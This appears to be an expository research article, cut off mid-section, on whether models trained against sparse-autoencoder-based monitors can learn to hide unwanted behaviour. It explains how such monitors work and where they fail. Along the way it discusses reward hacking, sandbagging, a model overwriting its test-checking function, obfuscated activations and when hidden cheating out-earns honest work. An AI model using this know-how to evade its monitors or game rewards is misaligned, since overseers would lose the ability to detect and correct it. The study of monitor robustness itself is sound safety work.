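# Can a model trained against a monitor built on sparse autoencoders learn to hide from it?

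## How a sparse autoencoder becomes a monitor, and what puts it under pressure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features. Researchers developed SAEs to make language models easier to interpret. Some have since used them to build monitors that raise an alarm when features linked to something unwanted become active, such as features for a customer's phone number or for an attempt to cheat on a test. These monitors may become unreliable when training rewards a model for not triggering them. The model might drop the unwanted behaviour, or it might keep the behaviour and change the accompanying internal state so that the monitor misses it. Researchers disagree about how well an SAE guards against the second outcome, and much of the disagreement concerns how the SAE computes its features.

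### From activation to code

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 entries. A single entry seldom means anything by itself. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rest on the working assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, that there are far more concepts than entries, and that only a few concepts matter for any one token. The idea predates language models, and SAEs descend from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning (Barez, Wu et al., *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

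An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a rule $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This gives the code $f(x)$. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent and corresponds to one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its atom. The atoms together form the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the atoms, weighted by the code. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, over many millions of activations. Nobody supplies the features in advance, so people or other models label the latents afterwards by looking at the text that activates each one.

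A sparse autoencoder needs a rule that keeps most latents at zero, because a dictionary with more atoms than the activation has entries could otherwise reconstruct every activation perfectly with every latent active. Three such rules are common.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the loss gains a term $\lambda \sum_i f_i$ that charges for every unit of latent activity. The SAE in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) maps 3,584 entries to 16,384 latents with $\lambda = 0.005$. It also holds every atom at length one. Without that restriction the network could dodge the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms.
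- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and discards the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed this rule for language models. It needs no penalty, since it fixes the number of active latents directly: the SAE in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) keeps 128 of 16,384.
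- **JumpReLU.** A value $z$ passes through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and becomes zero otherwise, so $\sigma(z) = z \cdot \mathbb{1}[z > \theta]$. Training usually learns a separate threshold for each latent.

With TopK, a latent can drop to zero just because other latents grew. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o using TopK with $k = 64$, then switched to JumpReLU for monitoring so that they could compute each latent independently.

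A toy case shows the whole computation. Take activations with two entries and a dictionary of three atoms, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with the labels "invoices", "recipes" and "passwords". Let the encoder use the same three vectors with a bias of $-1$ each, and let the decoder have no bias. For the activation $x = (3, 0.5)$ the encoder gets $3 - 1 = 2$, $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ and $(1.8 + 0.4) - 1 = 1.2$. ReLU turns these into the code $(2, 0, 1.2)$. The decoder then returns

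$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0) + 1.2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.72,\ 0.96).$$

The difference $x - \hat{x} = (0.28, -0.46)$ is the part of the activation that the latents don't reconstruct. The reconstruction loss is $0.28^2 + 0.46^2 = 0.29$, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds $0.32$. TopK with $k = 1$ would keep only "invoices", giving the code $(2, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction loss would rise to $1.25$, and the "passwords" latent would be zero for the same activation.

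In practice, a substantial fraction of a sparse autoencoder's latents are not sparse and fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Sun and colleagues found that many of these latents track real properties of the text, such as a token's position in its sentence.

### Reading an alarm off the code

A dictionary monitor is a detector that reads latents. The simplest version compares one latent with a threshold. In the toy case, a monitor set to trigger when the "passwords" latent exceeds 1 would trigger under ReLU but not under TopK.

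The other version feeds many latents to a classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give a typical recipe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They average each latent over the training examples that have the property of interest and over those that lack it. They then keep the 16 or 128 latents whose two averages differ most and fit a logistic regression to them. The classifier adds a bias to a weighted sum of the latents and converts the result to a probability. With weights $(-0.5, 0, 2)$ and a bias of $-1$, the ReLU code above scores $-1 + 2.4 - 1 = 0.4$, a probability of 0.60. The TopK code scores $-2$, a probability of 0.12.

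The operator then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the alarm sounds. Suppose a system produces 100,000 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones in a day, and the operator will tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%. The operator sets the threshold so that 1% of the harmless responses exceed it, which produces 1,000 false alarms. If 80 of the harmful responses also exceed it, recall at that false-positive rate is 80%. Only about 7% of the alarms are then correct, which is why operators of high-volume systems care about very low false-positive rates.

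*MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that the best text-reading monitors caught 80% to 90% of runs with reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) at a false-positive rate of 5%. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC needs no threshold, but it can obscure how well a detector performs at the threshold used in practice. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) doubled a small set of spam examples by adding synthetic ones. The AUC of their five best classifiers rose by 0.026 on average, while recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 0.104.

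A monitor's threshold should stay fixed when measuring how well the monitor holds up under pressure. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for its SAE-based safety classifier. It sets the threshold using only clean, harmless prompts, at a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and doesn't adjust it based on results from reworded or otherwise transformed prompts. With the threshold fixed, recall drops if the monitor stops responding to harmful prompts.

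### Two monitors in detail

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to strip personal data from the messages customers send to its AI agent. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector that the two companies built in 2025 and that Rakuten put into service. The detector uses activations from a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in parallel, rather than the agent's own activations. An SAE encodes the smaller model's activations at layer 12 into 32,768 latents, using a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a whole sequence of tokens. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then assigns each token to one of five classes: personal name, address, phone number, email address or none.

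Goodfire could not train the classifier on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on text written by a language model and tested on Rakuten's live traffic, in English and Japanese. The live messages varied more in format and length, and the types of personal data occurred in different proportions. On this traffic, the SAE classifier had better recall than every classifier Goodfire had trained on raw activations. But DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, did equally well when a hit required the exact boundaries of an item such as an address, and did better when a hit only had to cover half of the item.

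Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96% for the detector, against 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find personal data. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of alarms that are right.) The gap is a strong argument for reading activations, but it doesn't show how much the SAE contributes.

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) presents TopicScope, which detects when an assistant drifts off topic. It labels every token of a response with one of seven topics, including law, finance and healthcare. A model computes the activation at a token in the same way whether it is reading finished text (prefill) or writing the text itself (decode), so a detector trained on the former should also work on the latter.

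Mallagundla and Patel had a language model write 10,000 conversations with topic labels. They ran these through Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and took latents from ready-made JumpReLU SAEs at the last ten layers. In the main versions they kept 150 latents per layer, giving the detector 1,500 inputs per token. They fed the latents to one of three small sequence models: a recurrent network (GRU), a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) or a Transformer.

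Detectors whose latents were chosen using the topic labels scored between 94.9 and 96.8 macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over topics. Choosing the latents by total activity alone was riskier and lowered the GRU's score on the larger model by nine points. On responses that Gemma wrote itself, the detectors with label-chosen latents assigned at least 90% of the tokens to a topic that the prompt had asked for.

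Mallagundla and Patel then tested perturbations by inserting jokes and small talk at topic boundaries, removing a topic, reordering the passages, or swapping a passage for another on the same subject. No edit lowered macro-F1 by more than 5 points. Reordering caused the largest drop, in the Transformer, which could attend to the whole prompt and had trained only on responses that followed the prompt's order. Some of the scores behind the average fell further. With one of the GRU detectors, inserted asides lowered precision on the general news topic from 84% to 61%.

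They also trained the same detectors on raw activations for comparison. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with latents chosen by a statistical test on the topic labels:

| Detector | Macro-F1, SAE latents | Macro-F1, raw activations | Parameters, SAE latents | Parameters, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 96.4 | 96.3 | 2.1M | 20.7M |
| ConvNeXt | 95.5 | 97.5 | 3.6M | 9.7M |
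| Transformer | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.4M | 7.6M |

Using the SAE made the detector smaller and gave it labelled inputs, but did not make it more accurate. The results also don't show that the SAE made the detector stable under editing, because Mallagundla and Patel did not repeat the perturbations on the raw-activation detectors.

### Whether latents beat plain probes

A plain probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that uses raw activations rather than SAE latents. Proponents of SAEs expected classifiers built on latents to do better, especially when data are scarce or the test data differ from the training data, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

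Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, under data scarcity, class imbalance, wrong labels and shifts in the kind of text. They checked whether a researcher who picks the best method on validation data does better on test data when SAE probes are among the options. On average, adding SAE probes did not help in any setting where they could make this comparison. In the other two settings, a plain logistic regression matched or beat the SAE probe when the two were compared directly.

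In one failure, a latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 on detecting harmful requests, a task closer to safety. A plain probe had an AUC above 0.99 on a test set with jailbreaks (prompts designed to stop a model from refusing) that were absent from training. The best single latents could not fit the training set well. Classifiers over about twenty latents could, but they did worse than the probe on the test set.

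The SAE's latents miss part of the signal. A plain probe also did worse on the new jailbreaks when it read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that 74% of one probe's margin came from the part of the activation that the SAE left unexplained. Because nobody knows a language model's true features, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features. Plain probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on them, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

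However, Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, found that SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on GPT-4o when the compute budget didn't allow an extra prompt to the model. Their SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a passage. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tested this method and were suspicious of it. In their tests, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. That rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used maxima over the whole text and the raw-activation probes still used one token. It fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text, through learned attention weights.

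That objection does not refute the Rakuten result, because Goodfire included attention probes among its baselines and the SAE classifier still performed better on live traffic. The result surprised Goodfire, which suggested that it might be due to a larger gap between training and test data than in earlier studies, a smaller dictionary relative to the activation, labels for single tokens instead of whole prompts, or the Japanese text. There is some support for the Japanese text explanation, since the advantage disappeared in tests on synthetic data using only English.

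Critics have also called the negative studies unfair. One objection in the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* is that using a single layer for all tasks puts SAE probes at a disadvantage, since a concept that takes many latents at that layer might take only a few at another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that plain probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, and that the remedy is to keep sparse coding but learn better dictionaries.

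The negative results seem to me the stronger evidence because they are broader and use tougher baselines, though Rakuten is a real exception whose cause is still unclear.

Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to build a monitor on a sparse autoencoder. The remaining reasons are that the detector is smaller, its inputs are labelled, and a sparse code may be harder to manipulate than a raw activation.

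### Three sources of pressure

Optimisation pressure is any search or training that favours states the monitor does not flag. If it succeeds, it produces an obfuscated activation, which the monitor scores as harmless even though the behaviour it is meant to detect is present. Chosen inputs, ordinary training that does not involve the monitor, and training whose objective includes the monitor can all make it less reliable, but they differ in what they can change.

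Someone who chooses inputs searches for text that gets past the detector and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The search can reach only activations that those weights produce for some text. The Rakuten detector faces only this kind of pressure, because it reads customers' messages through a frozen model. The jailbreaks in the test by Smith and colleagues are also chosen inputs, but their inventors chose them to defeat the model's refusals, not the probe. The plain probe's near-perfect score is therefore good evidence that it detects jailbreaks in circulation, but little evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who can query it.

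Ordinary training changes a model's activations even when it has nothing to do with the monitor, and a dictionary fitted to the old activations may describe the new ones badly. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* by fine-tuning three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data with varying shares of reward hacking. Their monitor standardises and compresses the latents, computes a probability of hacking for each token and layer, averages these, and raises an alarm at 0.5. They fitted it only to versions of each model trained on 0% and 100% hacking data, then applied it to versions trained on 5%, 10%, 50% and 90%. Its F1 on these unseen versions was between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. The monitor still worked reasonably well, though the unseen versions were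 trained on mixtures of the same two kinds of data, and nothing in their training rewarded a low monitor score.

When the training objective includes the monitor, the model's weights change in response to the monitor's output. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways of doing this with a model that learns to overwrite the function that checks its code. A penalty lowers the reward for every sample that the monitor flags, while screening drops flagged samples from the update. Both methods favor honest work, but they also favor any cheating that the monitor misses. Goodfire guarded against this risk in a project on hallucinations that used probes as a source of reward. It ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model so that the model in training would not learn to evade them.

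None of the perturbations in the TopicScope or Rakuten tests belongs to this last category. Mallagundla and Patel picked their jokes and reorderings without regard to the detector's score, and Rakuten's customers wrote their messages with no detector in mind. A monitor can withstand changes like these and still fail under optimisation. Suppose the monitor misses one in a thousand variants of some harmful response. Its recall on random variants will be 99.9%, but a process that tries 5,000 independent variants and keeps the lowest-scoring one will find a variant the monitor misses with probability $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. Only a worst-case guarantee can rule that out. Sparse coding theory has such guarantees for dictionaries that meet conditions like the restricted isometry property (RIP), which requires a dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse code.

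## The view that optimisation will find what the dictionary misses

A simple argument suggests that a monitor without such a guarantee will eventually fail under optimisation pressure. It has three premises:

1. The monitor computes a fixed function of the activations.
2. Many different activations can produce the same behaviour.
3. An optimiser that gains from a quiet monitor will move towards activations that the monitor scores low.

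If all three hold, the alarm should stop while the behaviour continues. The argument doesn't depend on sparsity, so it applies just as well to plain probes. A sparse dictionary could still change how many low-scoring activations there are and how hard they are to reach.

Part of the argument is mathematics. The monitor is a fixed function until someone refits it, and many activations share a code. A small change at right angles to the encoder vectors of all the active latents leaves the code exactly as it was, provided no inactive latent crosses its threshold. An activation with 4,096 entries and 64 active latents has at least 4,032 independent directions of this kind. In the toy dictionary of invoices, recipes and passwords, every activation $(3, y)$ with $y$ below $-1$ has the code $(2, 0, 0)$.

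The remaining questions are empirical. A direction that the monitor ignores is useful for hiding only if the model's later layers can produce the behaviour from it, and we can't determine that from the mathematics of the encoder. It is also uncertain whether optimisation will lead to hiding, because the model can also avoid triggering the monitor by giving up the behaviour.

There is evidence that hiding places exist. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that activations can look harmless to internal monitors while the harmful behaviour persists, though this reduced performance on a complex coding task. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) found that SAE concept readings are fragile, since small changes to an input can alter them with little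 effect on the model's own activations.

### A signal spread over many directions

One reason to expect blind spots in a sparse dictionary is that a code with few active latents has to leave something out. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, worked out which kind of signal loses most. They model the activation of a language model that is reasoning through a problem as

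$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is a cue, a single direction that is present every time, such as the direction for the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning. The random vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, including phrasing and the order of steps. It is spread evenly over $n$ further directions, with a normally distributed coordinate of variance $1/n$ along each, so the expected energy (squared length) of the spread-out part is $b^2$.

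The other assumptions favour the SAE. All the directions are at right angles and the dictionary has an atom for each, so a code with no limit on active latents would rebuild $h$ perfectly. Any reconstruction error is therefore due to sparsity.

Under these assumptions each latent is simply the coordinate of $h$ along its atom, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest. The energy it keeps from the spread-out part, $R_K$, is at most $K$ times the largest squared coordinate. A standard bound on the largest of $n$ normal variables then gives

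$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{b^2} \le \frac{K}{n}\,\bigl(2\ln(2n) + 2\bigr).$$

For $K = 32$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the right-hand side is $0.016 \times (16.6 + 2)$, or about 0.30, so on average at least 70% of the spread-out energy ends up in the unexplained part. The bound is loose because it treats all 32 coordinates as if they were as large as the largest. Working directly from the normal distribution gives a kept share of about 12%, and keeping half the energy would take roughly 250 active latents.

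TopK drops the cue with probability at most $2n\,e^{-a^2 n/(2b^2)}$. Suppose the cue has 2% as much energy as the spread-out part, so that $a^2 = 0.02\,b^2$. The bound is then $4{,}000 \times e^{-20}$, or about 8 in a million. The code almost always keeps the whole cue but only about an eighth of the spread-out part, which has fifty times the energy.

An L1 penalty has a similar effect. It shrinks every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets those with magnitude below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and the same 2,000 directions, at most 3% of the spread-out energy remains, while the cue shrinks from 0.14 to 0.09.

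The theorem suggests how a dictionary monitor could fail. The monitor's designers pick latents that distinguish the unwanted behaviour from ordinary text, but those latents may respond to a cue that usually accompanies the behaviour. If the model drops the cue and keeps the behaviour, the sparse code will contain little that the monitor can use to detect it.

How far the theorem carries over to real models depends mostly on the assumption that $g$ is evenly spread and different every time. A real behaviour probably uses some directions more than others, and SAE training can place atoms along those directions. Even a signal that combines 2,000 directions needs only one atom if the combination is always the same. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer plain probes. Since $g$ averages to zero along every direction, a linear classifier on the raw activation gains nothing from it either.

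Ma and colleagues call the analysis a motivation for their experiments, which tested whether real latents behave like cue detectors. They ran 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method across six open models. In each, they took up to 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each latent, they then took a few of the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted them into text without reasoning. In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 and a distilled DeepSeek model, this raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the latents, counting weak effects. In the two Gemma 2 models, the share was between 43% and 56%, and the effects were smaller.

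For latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what each latent detects. It then looked for text without reasoning that activated the latent and for paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 latents in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of 117 latents from three other models. In a small additional test, amplifying three of the top latents either lowered scores on two benchmarks or did not change them.

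These results are good evidence against trusting a latent's label, but weaker evidence about monitors. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, and a latent could fail the test while still being right most of the time. Ma and colleagues also examined latents one at a time, and accept that information about reasoning may be distributed across many of them. More broadly, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) attributes many negative findings about SAEs to reading single directions when the concept lies on a curved surface that several latents cover together. A classifier over many latents could therefore detect a behaviour that no single latent tracks.

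### Gaps in the encoder and in the dictionary

The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary whose atoms do not interfere with one another. Real dictionaries have more atoms than the activation has entries, so the atoms cannot all be at right angles to one another. The resulting interference can make a single pass through the encoder miss a feature that is present.

An example from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an encoder can miss a feature even when the dictionary contains the right atom. The dictionary has three atoms in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart: $(0, 1)$, $(0.87, -0.5)$ and $(-0.87, -0.5)$. The activation $(0.17, 0.3)$ equals $0.4$ times the first atom plus $0.2$ times the second. An encoder that uses the same three vectors, with ReLU and no bias, returns the code $(0.3, 0, 0)$. The second latent is zero because the first atom's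 contribution along the second direction, $-0.2$, exactly cancels the second feature's own $0.2$. A monitor on the second latent would therefore not fire.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE of this simple form recovers the true features when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, and show that recovery can fail when several are active together. Their analysis leaves out biases and the L1 penalty, so it does not transfer directly to the SAEs people use.

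Rare features are a more worrying gap. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations by combining 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at once. The most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. TopK, the best of the four SAE types, recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types still recovered almost none.

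The bias towards frequent features comes from reconstruction loss, because an atom for something that occurs three times in a million tokens hardly reduces the average error. But a safety monitor often looks for behaviour that is rare in the SAE's training text. An SAE may also miss concepts that do not fit the assumption built into its design about how concepts are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that these assumptions differ. ReLU and JumpReLU are built on the assumption that a flat boundary separates concepts, and TopK on the assumption that concepts differ in angle.

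Some of these gaps may be repairable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested methods on combinations of artificial concepts withheld from training. Given the true dictionary, an algorithm that searched for the best sparse code for each input predicted a concept-based label with about 97% accuracy for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. With the SAE's learned dictionary, the same algorithm did no better than the SAE's own encoder, because the dictionary's atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

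Better dictionaries would therefore remove part of the problem, but they are hard to learn. With 10,000 concepts, the codes from a classical dictionary-learning method had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the true concepts. A better dictionary also would not help with the evenly spread signal in Ma and colleagues' theorem, because the dictionary there is already perfect.

### What happens on unfamiliar data

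Shifts in the data are a milder test of a monitor than optimisation against it. If latents stop tracking a concept when the wording or language changes, an optimiser may easily find states that the monitor misses.

Kantamneni and colleagues used eight datasets with such a shift. Two were harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment, three changed the language, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes may have done poorly there because they relied on latents only accidentally linked to the task. To check, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank eight latents by relevance on three of the tasks and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it.

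The latents were the larger problem. The living-room latent, which had failed in French, responded more strongly to the English phrase than to its translation into any of 15 languages.

More suitable training data helps somewhat. When Smith and colleagues continued training their SAEs on chat data, the gap to a plain probe on harmful requests closed by about half. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to judging SAEs by such comparisons. He thought a classifier restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than a plain probe even if the SAE decomposed every activation perfectly. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about SAEs in general, but a monitor that misses a harmful request has failed either way. The objection also doesn't explain the plain probe's weaker results on the SAE's reconstruction.

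Changes to SAE training can recover a little of the loss. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) targets feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays at zero when a more specific latent is active. For example, a latent for words starting with S might not respond to "short" because "short" has its own latent. A monitor may therefore rely on a latent whose label looks accurate but omits such exceptions.

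Absorption arises because the SAE can use one fewer latent when concepts regularly occur together. Masked training breaks up these patterns by giving each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "..." before the language model processes the text. The SAE then trains on the resulting activations in the usual way. With 20 active latents, masking raised an absorption score, where higher is better, from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia 160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma 2 2B. With 160 active latents, there was little absorption to remove, and masking made almost no difference.

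Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tested masking on the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues. It improved the average AUC slightly, by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma, but probes on raw activations still did better. Neither the masks nor the shifted datasets were chosen to stop a monitor from raising an alarm.

### Whether training would find the same states

A successful attack through chosen inputs shows that some internal states let the model carry out the behaviour while the monitor's score stays low. It does not show that training would reach those states. An attacker needs only one input that works and can discard every failure, whereas training has to change the weights so that the score stays low across many inputs while the model still does everything else the reward requires. Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model already does. If none of its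 attempts combines the behaviour with a low score, reinforcement learning cannot reward that combination, and dropping the behaviour may be the easier way to lower the score.

In other respects, training is a stronger threat than adversarial inputs, because it can produce activations that the original weights cannot and can accumulate small changes over thousands of updates. A monitor that resists every adversarial input might therefore still fail during training. Only experiments that include the monitor in the training objective can test this directly.

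The design of the monitor also matters. Bailey and colleagues found some probe architectures more robust than others, so a fixed detector with blind spots may still be hard to evade. The argument from the three premises does not account for these differences. It shows that evasion is possible in principle, but not how much optimisation it takes.

The drop in performance that Bailey and colleagues measured when a model wrote SQL, a language for querying databases, could also deter evasion. Whether it does depends on how much reward the behaviour adds. Suppose cheating on a task adds 10 points of reward, an alarm subtracts 20 and hiding subtracts 3. Hidden cheating then earns 7 points more than honest work, while open cheating earns 10 less. If hiding subtracts 12, honest work earns the most. A larger penalty for alarms lowers the reward for open cheating but does not change whether hidden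 cheating earns more than honest work.

It is therefore encouraging that hiding reduced performance on one complex task, but that result is not enough to rely on. Hiding may reduce performance very little when the behaviour is simple, such as revealing a single fact, because the model has less to compute while avoiding detection. On hard tasks, hiding is likely to reduce performance more, but the model also has more to gain from cheating because honest attempts fail more often.

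## The view that sparse coding theory limits how far a code can move

An activation that the monitor scores low may exist, but the model has to reach it, and a long move probably disturbs more of the model's computation than a short one. The argument that optimisation will find the monitor's blind spots doesn't account for this distance. For a given activation, sparse coding theory gives a radius within which no change can prevent the monitor from raising an alarm, whatever the direction of the change and however long the optimiser searches.

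This view assumes that a dictionary's atoms point in well-separated directions and that only a few are active at once. Exchanging one active atom for another then moves the activation a long way, so two very different sparse codes cannot represent nearly the same activation. A small change in the activation should therefore change the code only a little. The score of a classifier that reads the code would also change only a little, and if it had been above the alarm threshold by some margin, the alarm would stay on.

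### Sparse coding as an optimisation problem

An SAE's encoder computes the code in one pass. Classical sparse coding instead searches for the code that best balances accuracy against sparsity. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, build their guarantee on this kind of encoder. For a dictionary $D$ whose columns are atoms of length one, the code of an activation $x$ is

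$$\varphi(x) = \arg\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

This is the Lasso, a method from statistics. It resembles the training loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but the dictionary is fixed, the minimisation runs separately for each activation, and latents can be negative.

The unexplained part of $x$ is $r = x - D\varphi(x)$. At the solution, the absolute value of each atom's inner product with $r$ is exactly $\lambda$ if the atom is active and at most $\lambda$ if it is inactive. If this value exceeded $\lambda$ for an inactive atom, switching the atom on would reduce the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it added.

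The toy dictionary has the atoms $(1, 0)$ for "invoices", $(0, 1)$ for "recipes" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "passwords". With $\lambda = 1$ and the activation $(3, 0)$, the code $(2, 0, 0)$ leaves the residual $r = (1, 0)$. The inner products of $r$ with the three atoms are 1, 0 and 0.6, so the conditions hold and this is the Lasso code. The earlier one-pass ReLU encoder returns $(2, 0, 0.8)$ for the same activation. It activates "passwords" only because that atom overlaps with "invoices", whereas the Lasso sets "passwords" to zero because "invoices" already explains the overlap.

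### How well separated the atoms are

Mutual coherence, $\mu$, is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. The toy dictionary's pairs have inner products of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so its coherence is 0.8. Coherence ranges from 0, for a dictionary whose atoms are all at right angles, to 1, for a dictionary that contains the same atom twice.

A single unusual pair of atoms can determine the coherence of a dictionary. The Babel function $\mu_{(s)}$ is less sensitive to such a pair because it measures the largest total overlap between one atom and any $s$ others. In the toy dictionary, $\mu_{(1)} = 0.8$ and $\mu_{(2)} = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. In a dictionary where one pair overlaps by 0.5 and every other pair by 0.01, ten times the coherence is 5, while $\mu_{(10)}$ is 0.59.

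The restricted isometry property (RIP) concerns whole codes instead of pairs of atoms. The RIP constant $\eta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1 - \eta_s)\|z\|_2^2 \le \|Dz\|_2^2 \le (1 + \eta_s)\|z\|_2^2$$

holds for every code $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. A constant near 0 means that the dictionary also nearly preserves the distance between two codes whose difference is that sparse.

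The toy dictionary has $\eta_2 = 0.8$. The codes $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ are 1.41 apart, but their activations are only 0.63 apart, so changing the activation by 0.63 turns pure "recipes" into pure "passwords". At $s = 3$ the constant reaches 1 and the protection disappears. The codes $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ produce the same activation, but a monitor on the "passwords" latent would raise an alarm for the second code but not the first.

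Computing $\eta_s$ for a particular dictionary is generally intractable, because the number of possible sets of active atoms explodes. Coherence and the Babel function are easy to compute, and they bound it:

$$\eta_s \le \mu_{(s-1)} \le (s-1)\,\mu.$$

For instance, with a coherence of 0.05 and 11 active atoms, $\eta_{11}$ is at most 0.5. With 21 active atoms, the coherence bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out, although $\eta_{21}$ itself may be much smaller.

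### What the classical theorem promises

The best-known stability result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long sparse vector from few measurements. Translated to activations, the setting of Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, is

$$x = Dz_0 + e, \qquad \|e\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

Here $z_0$ is a true code with at most $k$ non-zero entries, and $e$ is an arbitrary error. Among all codes whose reconstruction lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the recovery procedure picks the code $\hat z$ with the smallest L1 norm. This is a close relative of the Lasso, with a limit on the error in place of a price on activity. If $\eta_{3k} + 3\eta_{4k} < 2$, then

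$$\|\hat z - z_0\|_2 \le C\,\epsilon,$$

where $C$ is about 8.82 for $\eta_{4k} = 0.2$ and 10.47 for $\eta_{4k} = 0.25$. With the first value, an error of 0.05 in the activation puts the recovered code at most 0.44 from the true one.

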